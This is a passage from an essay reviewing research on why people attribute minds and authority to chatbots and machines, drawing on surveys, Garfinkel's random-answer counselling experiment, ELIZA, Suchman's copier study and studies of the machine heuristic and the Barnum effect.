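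Shanahan and Singler explain that the software gives the model the whole conversation, with the speakers labelled as in a theatre script, and the model continues it. They use this arrangement to test what a character's lines can mean. When such a system produces "I often think about human history", the words cannot refer to thoughts that continue between replies, because the systems they describe did no computation between replies.

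Shanahan expects the line between playing a part and doing the real thing to shift. We can say more literally that an assistant believes something when it can check its statements against outside sources. When it makes purchases and sends emails for a user, the purchases and emails are real, and there is little difference between a played intention and a genuine one. By this standard, users have better grounds for attributing beliefs and plans to current agents than users had in 2024. Shanahan treats needs, desires and consciousness as separate and harder questions, so a user could be right that an agent has a plan but wrong that it has feelings.

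Role play is a recommended way to describe chatbots, but So and colleagues argue that users often don't follow it. In their view, chat interfaces show what language models share with people and hide the differences, so users forget that the human comparison was a metaphor. They point to people who take chatbots as romantic partners. But their argument is about design and includes no experiment, and extreme cases are weak evidence of what ordinary users believe.

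### How many people think AI has a mind

Surveys should help show how many users take the comparison literally, but their results depend heavily on the wording. The newest, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), asked AI practitioners and the public the same questions. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked US adults about ChatGPT. Two reviews report other researchers' results. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey on whether sentient AI already exists, and *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites forecasts. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research center at Elon University, surveyed language model users in January 2025 about what the models seem to express.

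| Question | Who answered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are AI models capable of thought and consciousness, or will they be? | Practitioners and the public | About half strongly rejected it | *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* |
| Is ChatGPT capable of conscious experience? | US adults | 67% allowed at least some possibility | Colombatto and Fleming |
| Does sentient AI already exist? | Representative sample of US adults | About 20% said it does | *AI and Consciousness* |
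| How likely is AI with subjective experience by 2034? | 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public | Median estimates of 25–30% | *The Sentience Readiness Index* |
| Does the model seem to express sadness? | 500 US users | 11% said it does | Imagining the Digital Future |

These figures are compatible. Someone could think it slightly possible that ChatGPT has experiences, deny that sentient AI exists today, and give it a one-in-four chance by 2034. A majority appears only when a survey counts everyone who does not completely rule out consciousness. The table's best estimate of outright belief is 20 percent, but that question covered AI in general, so a respondent could have said yes because of a secret laboratory system and still seen no mind in a chatbot. The question about sadness has a different weakness, because a person can say that a song seems sad without believing that it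 has feelings.

Respondents also have different things in mind when they see the word "AI". For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked US adults in February which technology they think of first. Chatbots led with 29 percent, robots and science fiction followed with 8 percent, and 3 percent named search engines. When people are asked whether "AI" is conscious, some are therefore thinking of film robots, and very few are thinking of a search box or a risk score.

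People can hold views about a machine's ability, and be right, without attributing any experience to it. In July, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* (2026) reported that 44 percent of Americans considered AI better than people at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18 percent considered it worse. On complex reasoning, the figures were 33 and 28 percent.

### Whether knowing more about AI lowers attribution

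According to three-factor theory, knowledge of AI should reduce anthropomorphism because it gives people something other than human psychology to reason with and may make the machine less puzzling. The most direct recent evidence for this is a 2026 study of laypeople and experts by Martina Mara and colleagues. As Yan and colleagues summarize the result, people who know more about AI anthropomorphize a language model less. According to the study's title, knowledge was also a better predictor than personality traits. But the result is a difference between people, and someone inclined to see computers as mere machines may also be more inclined to study them. It therefore does not establish that a lesson on language models would change anyone's view.

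Experts and laypeople appear to hold similar views on AI consciousness. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, practitioners and the public both largely dismissed machine thought and consciousness, but only 42 percent of practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI will ever need protections like human rights. Researchers and the public in the forecasting survey also gave similar estimates for 2034. Expertise has not always kept people from attributing sentience to AI. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

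Evidence on experience with AI, as opposed to knowledge of how it works, is mixed. According to YouGov, Americans who use AI a lot are more likely than others to rate its reasoning above people's. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations among 1,530 US adults, and Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, scored consistently lower than the others. Young adults may be more used to chatbots, but they differ from older people in many other ways. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, users with either little or extensive experience of AI attributed somewhat more mind to the assistant. The effect of low knowledge was small and reversed in one of the checks.

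Knowing how a chatbot works may well reduce some attributions without changing others. A person who learns that a chatbot predicts tokens has a reason to stop thinking that an insult hurt it. But this knowledge is almost useless for predicting what the chatbot will output about ibuprofen. The mechanism is far too complicated to follow step by step, so even an engineer has to ask what a well-informed, helpful adviser would write. This need for the intentional stance would explain why experts, as Freire and colleagues note, also slip into describing AI systems in terms of intentions.

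### Measures that could separate belief from as-if talk

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that someone might have when saying that a chatbot is conscious. At one end, the speaker only has a reason to say the words, such as selling a companion app, giving the answer that seems expected in a survey, or showing loyalty to an online fan group. Others pretend for fun, or decide to treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution without judging that they are. After these come partial belief, ordinary belief that responds to evidence, biased belief that resists it, and delusion.

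For Peters, even a false belief can be reasonable, as long as the user changes their mind when better evidence arrives. A first-time user who knows little about AI judges a fluent chatbot by its behavior, which is also how people judge one another.

A single questionnaire item cannot distinguish these attitudes, and Peters notes that studies of consciousness attribution have so far used only self-report. Users' messages to a chatbot have the same weakness as evidence. Yan and colleagues count a message such as "What do you think?" as a sign that the user is treating the assistant as having a mind, and their two human coders agreed closely on such cases. But a person can type those words as casually as they would say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Yan and colleagues accept that people can write as if the assistant had a mind without believing it, or believe it without saying so.

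One alternative is to use indirect measures, such as an implicit association test. People sort words as fast as they can, and someone who links chatbots with consciousness should be quicker when the two share a response key. Peters also mentions guilt after insulting a chatbot. Both measures could reveal attitudes that users deny. But people also feel guilty about hurting characters in video games, so guilt alone would not rule out that users are engaging with a depiction.

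A better measure would examine what a person does with the belief. Someone who believes something draws further conclusions from it, even when nobody expects a particular answer, and gives it up or defends it when contrary evidence appears. Suppose the nameless chat window tells the woman that it has been worrying about her back. An experimenter could ask her to predict whether the system did anything relating to her between the two conversations, and pay her if she is right. She should answer yes if she literally believes the claim and no if she is playing along. The experimenter could then explain how the system works and ask her about a different chatbot a week later.

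Advice-taking, the usual behavioral measure, cannot show whether people think a machine has feelings, since they have good reason to follow a competent machine either way. Waytz and colleagues found that paying people to predict a robot made them anthropomorphize it more, so the experimenter should mention payment only after the conversation ends.

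## The view that users supply the meaning themselves

People who ask a question usually treat whatever comes next as the answer. Suppose someone asks a friend whether she is coming to a party, and she says, "I have an exam tomorrow." She hasn't said yes or no, but the person who asked assumes that she has replied, remembers that students stay in before exams, and concludes that she isn't coming. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought that people interpret each other this way throughout every conversation without noticing it, and that they keep doing so even when the other side contributes almost nothing.

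In Garfinkel's view, a user who feels understood by a machine has produced that feeling herself through an ordinary conversational skill, and she is not deluded. His explanation requires only that output appear where the user expects an answer, which happens in a search engine as well as in Clara's chat window. Reeves and Nass's explanation requires a social cue, and three-factor theory works best when people badly want to predict the machine.

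In a 1959 conference paper, *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), Garfinkel calls this skill the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. People treat each remark as evidence, or a "document", of some underlying pattern, and use what they believe about the pattern to interpret the remark. Someone who hears about the exam may conclude that the friend is having a stressful week. If she then fails to return a call, they attribute that to stress and take it as further evidence of a stressful week. The reasoning is circular, but people could hardly follow a conversation without it, because few remarks are clear on their own.

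### Random answers to personal questions

In the late 1950s Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that a psychiatry department was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a serious personal problem to an experimenter posing as a student counsellor in training, then asked yes-or-no questions. The counsellor listened from the next room and, after a standard pause, replied over an intercom, "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no." The student then unplugged the line from the wall so that the counsellor could not hear, recorded comments on the answer, plugged the line back in and asked the next question. After at least ten questions, the student summed up the exchange and gave an interview.

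The answers were unrelated to the questions, because Garfinkel had fixed the series beforehand with a table of random numbers. Everyone who asked the same number of questions received the same series. He prints the transcripts of two students who received the same first nine answers. One was Jewish and sensed that his father disliked his dating a girl who was not. The other was struggling with a physics degree.

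| Answer | The first student had asked whether | The second student had asked whether |
|---|---|---|
| No | he should go on dating the girl | he should change his major |
| Yes | he should talk to his father again | he could get a physics degree |
| Yes | he should date her if his father agreed only reluctantly | he could improve his study habits |
| Yes | his mother should find out what his father really thought | he had enough incentive to finish |
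| No | he should tell the girl about the trouble at home | he could study at home |
| No | he should ask her to convert if they married | he should study at school every evening |
| Yes | they should raise children in a neutral religion | he should study in the campus library |
| No | they should move away from their families | he could develop good study habits |
| No | they should tell the children about the difference or hide it | he could still get a physics degree |

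Each column reads like advice from someone with a point of view. The first adviser seems to favor openness within the family, and the second seems to lose faith in the student as the conversation goes on.

The second student asked, "Should I come to school every night after supper to do my studying?" The counsellor replied, "My answer is no." The student then recorded, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study." Garfinkel found that students very often credited the counsellor with a thought they had put into the question themselves. The word "no" takes its content from the question before it, so the student correctly understood what the answer meant in English. But he wrongly believed that somebody had considered his case and meant the answer as advice.

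Later answers changed what earlier ones seemed to mean. When an answer puzzled them, students waited for later ones to explain it, or asked another question to find out what the adviser "had in mind". When two answers conflicted, they decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, or didn't know enough about the problem. The physics student first heard that he could improve his study habits and later that he couldn't. He then asked whether, on that basis, the adviser still believed he could get the degree. The random "no" that followed sounded like a conclusion from the discussion, although it contradicted the second answer he had received.

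Students could even make sense of an answer that didn't fit the form of the question. The first student asked whether he and his wife should tell their children about the religious difference *or* let them believe the new religion was the original one. The answer was "no," and he said he rather agreed, because the children ought to know. Someone who wanted to keep the secret could have agreed with the same answer just as easily.

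Some students suspected a trick, but their suspicion faded when an answer made good sense. It was least likely to last when the answers matched what the student already thought and wanted to do. Those who suspected deception still looked for a pattern, taking each answer as a sign of how the adviser was deceiving them. They found it very hard to grasp the idea that the answers meant nothing.

The first student called the answers helpful and said they "had a lot of meaning to me". The second was "somewhat unhappy" and concluded that he should leave university and join the Air Force, and that it was pointless to study in the evenings. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) report in *Machine Down*, a study of Garfinkel's archive, that Garfinkel had run experiments of this type since 1946 and found that participants were often more satisfied with random answers. The 1959 paper, however, contains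 no satisfaction scores and no comparison group that received considered answers, so it is much better evidence of how people interpret the answers than of how much they like them. When the students learned of the deception, they were deeply embarrassed, and all were surprised at how much of the advice had been their own.

They had also believed, with good reason, that a human counsellor was answering. A university had introduced him and promised that he would answer as well as he could. The experiment therefore shows how much people will do to make sense of another person, but not whether they would do as much for a computer.

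### How ELIZA turned a sentence around

Some evidence on this comes from *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s. Users typed a sentence on an electric typewriter, and the program typed one back. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024), written by two of the researchers who found a printout of the program in MIT's archives, reports that it is only 411 lines long. The words for a conversation came from a separate file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist who mostly repeats the patient's remarks as questions.

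One example that Weizenbaum works through starts with the sentence "You are very helpful."

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". It replaces "you" with "I", which leaves "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the templates listed under that keyword. The first fits only sentences that contain "I remind you of", so it fails. The second is (0 I ARE 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This one fits, and it divides the sentence into four parts: an empty part, "I", "are", and "very helpful".
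3. The template comes with a list of replies. The program takes the first, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4, and replaces the number with the fourth part of the sentence.

The typewriter prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM VERY HELPFUL. The next time a sentence fits this template, the program uses the next reply on the list, DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM 4. None of these steps uses the meaning of "helpful", and "You are very triangular" would produce an equally fluent question.

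When the program finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes a sentence it built from an earlier remark and saved. In the best-known ELIZA conversation, a young woman complains about her boyfriend and her father, and then types the single word "Bullies." That contains no keyword, so the program prints a saved question, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ..." It looks as if a therapist has connected the two remarks.

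Weizenbaum points out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that every other reply in this conversation responds only to the line just before it, so any continuity comes from the reader. But the conversation is not a reliable record of a typical session. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's history, found several versions of the conversation with different wording, and signs that someone had edited the text by hand before publication.

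The role of therapist hid the program's ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum emphasizes that the speaker makes this assumption and credits the partner with all sorts of knowledge and insight in order to keep it. He told users to imagine that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to leave that role. When they left it, the replies quickly got worse. Users therefore started with a pattern they could fit each reply into, much as Garfinkel's students started with the idea of counselling.

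Weizenbaum describes what happens next much as Garfinkel does. A reply that is hard to interpret may even improve the user's opinion of the partner, because the user finds a cleverer reason for it. But once the user has made too many excuses for the partner, or the excuses contradict one another, the user decides that the partner is not so smart after all.

Even so, ELIZA's users did not supply all the meaning themselves. If a user typed "I know everybody laughed at me", a program that responded to the word "I" would give a dull reply. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who talk about everybody often have one particular person in mind, so ELIZA replied "Who in particular are you thinking of?" A user who found this perceptive was partly right. The program had no insight into the user, but Weizenbaum had written a good guess about people in general into its script.

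### The ELIZA effect and the credibility of machine output

Some of ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a machine. The most famous was Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum first took the episode as evidence of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book he put it more strongly, writing that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers now call the phenomenon the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that computers produce.

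The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion, since a person might also want to be alone to write in a diary without thinking that the diary understands her. Eisenmann and colleagues mention privacy as another possible reason for ELIZA's appeal, since a machine would not gossip. Better evidence is Weizenbaum's remark that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Those users held a false belief, though he doesn't report how many there were or what anyone had told them.

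In 1966, Weizenbaum's main worry extended beyond therapy to the important decisions people were increasingly making in response to computer output. Someone had to judge each time whether to believe the output, and if such a simple program could create an impression of understanding, it might also create an impression of sound judgment. He wanted researchers to make ELIZA's replies gradually worse to find the point at which users stopped believing them, or to tell some users that they were dealing with a machine and see what they came to think of it. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), the computer scientist Jeff Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for such research but never carried it out. Shrager also agrees with Garfinkel that the "illusion" relies on the normal process by which people interpret everything and requires no special failure of reasoning.

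### Breaking the conversation on purpose

Garfinkel saw ELIZA as a better version of his own experiment. In a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force, he noted that a researcher can know exactly which rules produce the machine's side of a conversation. If the conversation still seems reasonable to a user, the user's own methods must have supplied what the rules did not. He worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968 with researchers who had collaborated with Weizenbaum. At a meeting in March 1968, he compared the program to one of two violinists, because it supplies half of each exchange and nobody can tell what it is doing until the other player comes in.

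According to Garfinkel, people in a conversation assume that their partner follows the same rules as they do and is competent until proven otherwise. They let a vague remark pass in the hope that it will become clear, and they stretch the rules when something unexpected happens. These habits are hard to see when a conversation goes well, so he thought the way to expose them was to disrupt it deliberately.

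He did so in 1969 at the University of California, Los Angeles, with LYRIC, a program for teaching physics and mathematics that could also run ELIZA-like scripts. In one run he typed little more than hesitations. When he entered "Uh" and a row of dots, the program prompted him to elaborate. When he entered "Well" and more dots, it printed "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." A human listener would have realized he was searching for words and waited, but the program treated each pause as a finished statement. He finally typed that he knew what he wanted to say, then paused again. The program printed that its opinion wasn't important, followed by "MACHINE DOWN".

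In another run, his student William Korn answered the program's questions with the words of the Beatles song "Happiness Is a Warm Gun" until it printed a message saying it had to return control to its supervisor. Korn also wrote new scripts. One printed "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", so a user who mentioned problems with "my mother" would get a ridiculous reply. Two others made the replies partly random, which made the program more like the counsellor with the table of random numbers.

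These breakdowns showed that an ordinary user, without being asked, waits, distinguishes a pause from a statement, and keeps to a topic the program can handle. But Eisenmann and colleagues found only fifteen LYRIC runs in the archive, and the work seems to have stopped when Garfinkel's funding did. In the runs they describe, Garfinkel and Korn typed the input themselves and knew what they were trying to break. The runs therefore show what the program could not do, but not how ordinary users would have felt about it.

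In a note, Garfinkel also distinguished a finished transcript from a conversation still in progress. Someone reading a printout can see the whole exchange and notice that the program understood nothing, but the user had to decide what each line meant before seeing the next. This is a good reason not to call users foolish based on a transcript.

Eisenmann and colleagues go further and argue that the meanings users produce with ELIZA are not illusions, because participants achieve all meaning together. They recall a 1964 meeting at which the sociologist Erving Goffman insisted that witches are not real and that sociologists should say so. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist had "god damn better believe in witches", meaning that the job was to explain how people make witches real for one another.

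That is a sensible rule for studying how people interpret things, but it sets aside whether they are right. The physics student constructed coherent advice using skills that work well every day, but he would still have been badly mistaken to leave university because of a table of random numbers. He reasoned normally from a lie he had no reason to doubt, so "delusion" is the wrong word for his error.

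People do not treat every machine as a partner in conversation. Eisenmann and colleagues cite 2018 research by Porcheron and colleagues in which people dealt with voice assistants in terms of input and output. But a 2023 study by Korbut found that users in some settings do treat chatbots as conversational partners. Garfinkel's account explains how people make sense of a reply once they are looking for one, but it explains less about when they will look.

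### A photocopier that seemed to answer

The clearest case of such interpretation with an impersonal machine comes from Xerox. Customers could use only three or four of its copiers' many functions. Longer instructions overwhelmed people, and according to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), someone is said to have proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first. Xerox instead built a computerized help system that was supposed to communicate with the user.

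The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people using this system for the first time and analyzed the recordings in her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. According to a University of Cologne summary of the book, the machine inferred the user's plan from the actions it could detect, then used that plan to interpret the user's further actions. It could register an event such as a button press, but not a conversation between two puzzled people about what to do. Its designers had written all the instructions in advance, and the display changed when the machine detected the next expected event.

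Users nevertheless read the display as a comment on what they had just done. Eisenmann and colleagues note that they also found meaning in the pauses between instructions, although they knew they were using a copier. A repeated instruction might be the correct next step for another page, but users could take it as a sign that their last attempt had failed. The opposite mistake was harder to catch. A user could do something wrong that the machine registered as a normal step in a different task, then take the next instruction as confirmation that all was well.

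These users had better reason than Garfinkel's students to look for a connection, because the display did depend on their actions. But they were wrong to assume that the machine had noticed as much as a human helper would have. The system had no face or human name, so a designer could not have prevented this mistake by removing one. Close analysis of film can show how a misunderstanding develops step by step, but not how common such misunderstandings are. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman writes that Garfinkel's random counselling answers make DOCTOR's success easier to understand, because in both cases people interpret behavior as evidence of an intent behind it.

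### Whether readers find meaning or only supply it

Garfinkel described how people arrive at an interpretation, while philosophers and literary theorists have argued about whether the text contains any meaning for them to find. In a 1982 essay, the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking on a beach who sees lines in the sand that spell out a stanza by Wordsworth. A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza below the first. The walker may suspect that there is an author, perhaps the sea or Wordsworth's ghost. But if the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, they only resemble words. In their view, a text's meaning is the same thing as what its author intended, so marks without an author have no meaning.

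If chatbots have no intentions, then under this theory the advice about ibuprofen only looks like advice. That is hard to accept, since a translator could put even the stanza in the sand into French correctly or incorrectly. The usual reply distinguishes what a sentence means in a language from what somebody means by saying it. The marks in the sand would then have only the first kind of meaning, as would the counsellor's answers, which were ordinary English even though nobody meant them as advice.

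Bender and Koller address the reader's contribution more directly in their story of an octopus that has learned to imitate one of two stranded people from their messages alone. The other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has seen which replies usually follow such messages, so it praises the idea, and the castaway is satisfied. Bender and Koller comment that the castaway alone gives the reply its meaning, which is nearly what Garfinkel said about ELIZA. Praise is no help later, when a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

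A castaway can read meaning into a bland compliment, but cannot get from it a way to fight off a bear. When Bender and Koller published the story in 2020, they tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped. A current chatbot will give sensible suggestions. That doesn't prove that it understands bears, but the castaway cannot have supplied those suggestions.

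The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen question whether a model needs its own contact with the world for its words to refer to things. They draw on a common idea in the philosophy of language, that a word can refer because of its history of use. Someone who has picked up the name of the mathematician Peano, and believes mostly false things about him, still talks about Peano because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who knew him. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in sand would refer to nobody. Language models train on text by people whose words already had such histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for a model's words to refer. A critic can reply that a speaker must also intend to use a word as others do, and that a model has no such intention.

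Eisenmann and colleagues support Garfinkel by quoting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's remark that meaning "just ain't in the head". But Putnam's argument limits what a user can contribute to meaning. He observed that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by the word "elm", because what the word refers to depends on the trees and on other speakers who can tell the two kinds apart. Similarly, if the woman with the bad back takes "ibuprofen" to mean paracetamol, she has misunderstood the sentence, which is still about ibuprofen.

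### What changes when the output is correct

Whichever side is right about meaning, machine output can carry information that the user did not already have. The answers in Garfinkel's experiment carried none, because random numbers had settled them before the student spoke, so they did not depend on the questions. ELIZA's replies did depend on what the user typed, but they were made from the user's own words and a few stock phrases. A language model also draws on what it learned in training, so it can tell the woman that ibuprofen may raise her blood pressure even though nothing in her question implied it.

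Experimenters could therefore measure how much of an attribution is projection by giving some users the reply to another user's question, then comparing their relevance ratings with those of users who received replies to their own questions. Garfinkel's two students received the same answers, and both made sense of them. Vague statements about a reader's character would probably also seem relevant after a swap. The advice about ibuprofen would seem irrelevant to someone who had asked about hay fever, and a drop in rated relevance would show that users were responding to the content. Swapping replies to similar questions would make a harder test, because users might explain away the small mismatches.

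Correct output still requires interpretation. The woman has to work out that "blood pressure medicines" includes her tablets, and she does so without noticing. The documentary method helps her understand a correct reply, but the same method can do harm when a reply is mostly correct and contains one error. She may see a pattern of competent advice in the correct parts and interpret the error to fit it. If she reads in the chat window that she should avoid ibuprofen and later that she can take it, she may decide that the system has taken her dose into account, as Garfinkel's students decided that their adviser had learned more. His finding about suspicion suggests that she will be least likely to question an answer she was hoping for.

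Weizenbaum's own remedy was to make programs reveal their misunderstandings. He criticized DOCTOR for concealing them, and by 1967 he had written a new version of ELIZA that could calculate. In one exchange, a user typed in some rules of geometry and the radius of a ball so that the program could work out the ball's area. Before calculating, the program printed its assumption that the ball was a circle and asked whether to go on. When the user typed "no", it proposed a sphere. The user agreed, and the program printed 1256.6359, which is correct to within about a thousandth. The user had supplied the rules and corrected the assumption, but the program had calculated the area.

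## The view that output gains authority by coming from a machine

Garfinkel's students took random answers seriously partly because a university had told them that a counsellor was answering. According to a fourth view of attribution, people can be more willing to accept the pharmacy's "7 out of 10, high" because it doesn't come from a person. A pharmacist might be tired or hope to sell the woman a different painkiller, whereas software seems to have no stake in what she buys. She may suppose that the score is based on the records of thousands of patients. She also can't ask why the score isn't a 6, so she never hears the hesitation a person might show when questioned.

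Some of these reasons are better than others. The claim to broad knowledge has some basis, since a current language model has trained on far more medical text than any pharmacist could read. Objectivity is more doubtful, because people chose which facts affect the score and the cutoff for "high", and their mistakes would look as impersonal as everything else on the screen. Users also have no reason to believe the score just because nobody can question it.

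If this view is right, removing Clara's name and photograph might make users less likely to see a mind behind the advice but more likely to follow it.

### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University, introduced the idea of the machine heuristic. He argues that when an interface shows people that a machine is doing the work, they think of a stereotype, such as that machines are accurate or keep secrets, and apply it without checking whether it holds in that case. In CASA, by contrast, human-like cues trigger social habits.

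Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They had 160 people book flights and found that participants gave their card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. But in an article from Penn State, Sundar said that the kind of agent made no difference to people who didn't already believe in the heuristic. He thought the others might trust machines because machines don't gossip or intend to misuse anyone's data. That is true of the software, but he warned that the people who develop and run it could exploit that trust. Handing over a card number differs from believing advice, so the experiment supports the view only indirectly.

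The stereotype is also partly negative. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which presents a seven-item scale for measuring the belief, identifies six sets of labels that people associate with machines, including "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous". In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgments. In their study of content moderation, individual differences relating to trust helped predict which version a user applied.

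Because the theory has two opposite versions, it can explain almost any result after the fact. It needs to predict when people will defer to a machine and when they won't, and research on algorithms offers a partial answer.

### When people distrust the algorithm

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. When people estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, they relied more on the same advice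 if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two experiments differed in what participants knew about the algorithm. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make errors, and they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar ones. Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm making errors. Their preference for algorithmic advice also weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and experienced forecasters discounted the advice, which made their estimates less accurate.

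Trust in a machine's output also depends on the kind of question. In 2019, Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, and more when a task was presented as more objective. A numerical score for a drug interaction, with no visible history of mistakes, should therefore carry a lot of authority. But that same year, Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. The woman might accept that the score is right for most patients but doubt that it is right for her.

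The limits of machine authority are clearer on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants made moral choices when presented with opinions from other people or from an AI. Some who faced other people described tension and a fear of judgment. One participant in the AI group asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and another felt "unquestionably superior to AI". But a third said that the AI had confirmed the right direction and that choosing without it would have been harder. These few interview remarks suggest that an impersonal source can inform people's choices without making them fear embarrassment.

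The authority people give to AI also varies with their preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compares 1,279 people who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI and 615 who chose a human. Those who chose AI thought it gave better advice than humans and was much less judgmental. Those who chose a human thought humans gave better advice and were no more judgmental. People may have chosen the source they already trusted, or praised a source more because they had chosen it.

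### Personal predictions that fit anybody

People can also credit a machine with knowing them personally when its output would fit almost anyone. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this tendency in 1948, long before there were chatbots. He gave the 39 students in his class a personality test, and a week later he gave each of them a description of their character. On average, they rated how well it fitted them at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Every student had received the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. One statement was that the student was sometimes extroverted and sociable and at other times introverted and reserved.

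The tendency to accept such general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself became known as the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Forer's students were wrong to think that the description distinguished them from their classmates, and that the test had therefore revealed something about them. The description fit them because it fits most people, who are sociable on some days and reserved on others.

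In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) carried out a similar deception with AI. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test, and invested $10,000 of pretend money over ten rounds of a game. They then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly based one each on astrology, their personality profile and an AI's analysis of their play.

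The researchers wrote the predictions beforehand. Half the participants were told by all three sources that they made rational decisions and would earn above-average returns, and the other half that they were impulsive and would earn below-average returns. In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the predictions from different sources differ only in their opening lines. The astrology version begins with the Moon and Saturn, while the AI version begins, "Within the digital echo of your actions, AI sifts through the noise".

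Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on whether it was valid, personal, reliable and useful. In the statistical model, the flattering AI prediction scored 5.10 for validity among the reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and the personality test scored about the same as AI. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, a larger difference than the one between AI and astrology. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but the unflattering AI prediction scored only about 3.9, just under the midpoint of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis on the same 238 people, reports that the flattering predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful.

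Several beliefs predicted acceptance of the AI's prediction:

| Characteristic of the participant | Relation to how valid the AI's prediction seemed |
|---|---|
| Paranormal beliefs | Higher, by roughly 0.4 points for a typical difference between people (one standard deviation) |
| Positive attitude to AI | Higher, by roughly 0.3 points for a typical difference |
| Interest in their own future investing | Higher, by 0.27 points for each step on a five-point scale |
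| Conscientiousness | Lower, by 0.15 points for each step on a seven-point scale |
| Age | Lower, by 0.02 points for each year |
| Analytic thinking | No significant relation |
| Familiarity with the source | No significant relation |

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's, and Lee and colleagues call this a kind of superstition about AI. A simpler explanation is that all three predictions made the same claim about the participant, so anyone who considered themselves rational with money had a reason to agree with all three. The paranormal scale is also broad, since it includes belief in God and in heaven and hell. Participants had just played ten rounds of a game that an AI could in principle have analyzed, so it was not absurd to believe its prediction, though they mistakenly assumed that the researchers were telling the truth.

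The experiment didn't include predictions from a human financial adviser or predictions with no stated source. It therefore can't show that the AI label added authority, only that the label worked better than astrology.

### Giving up a dollar because of an AI label

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested behavior instead of ratings. They used a small-stakes version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The AI had supposedly already made its prediction, and nothing could change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

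Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may leave the dollar in Box A anyway, reasoning that Box B is full for people who do so. No AI actually predicted anything. For comparison, other participants heard that a random device had filled Box B. In another study, participants read about similar choices in everyday life, such as whether a job applicant should turn down a second interview because the first company may have predicted that choice.

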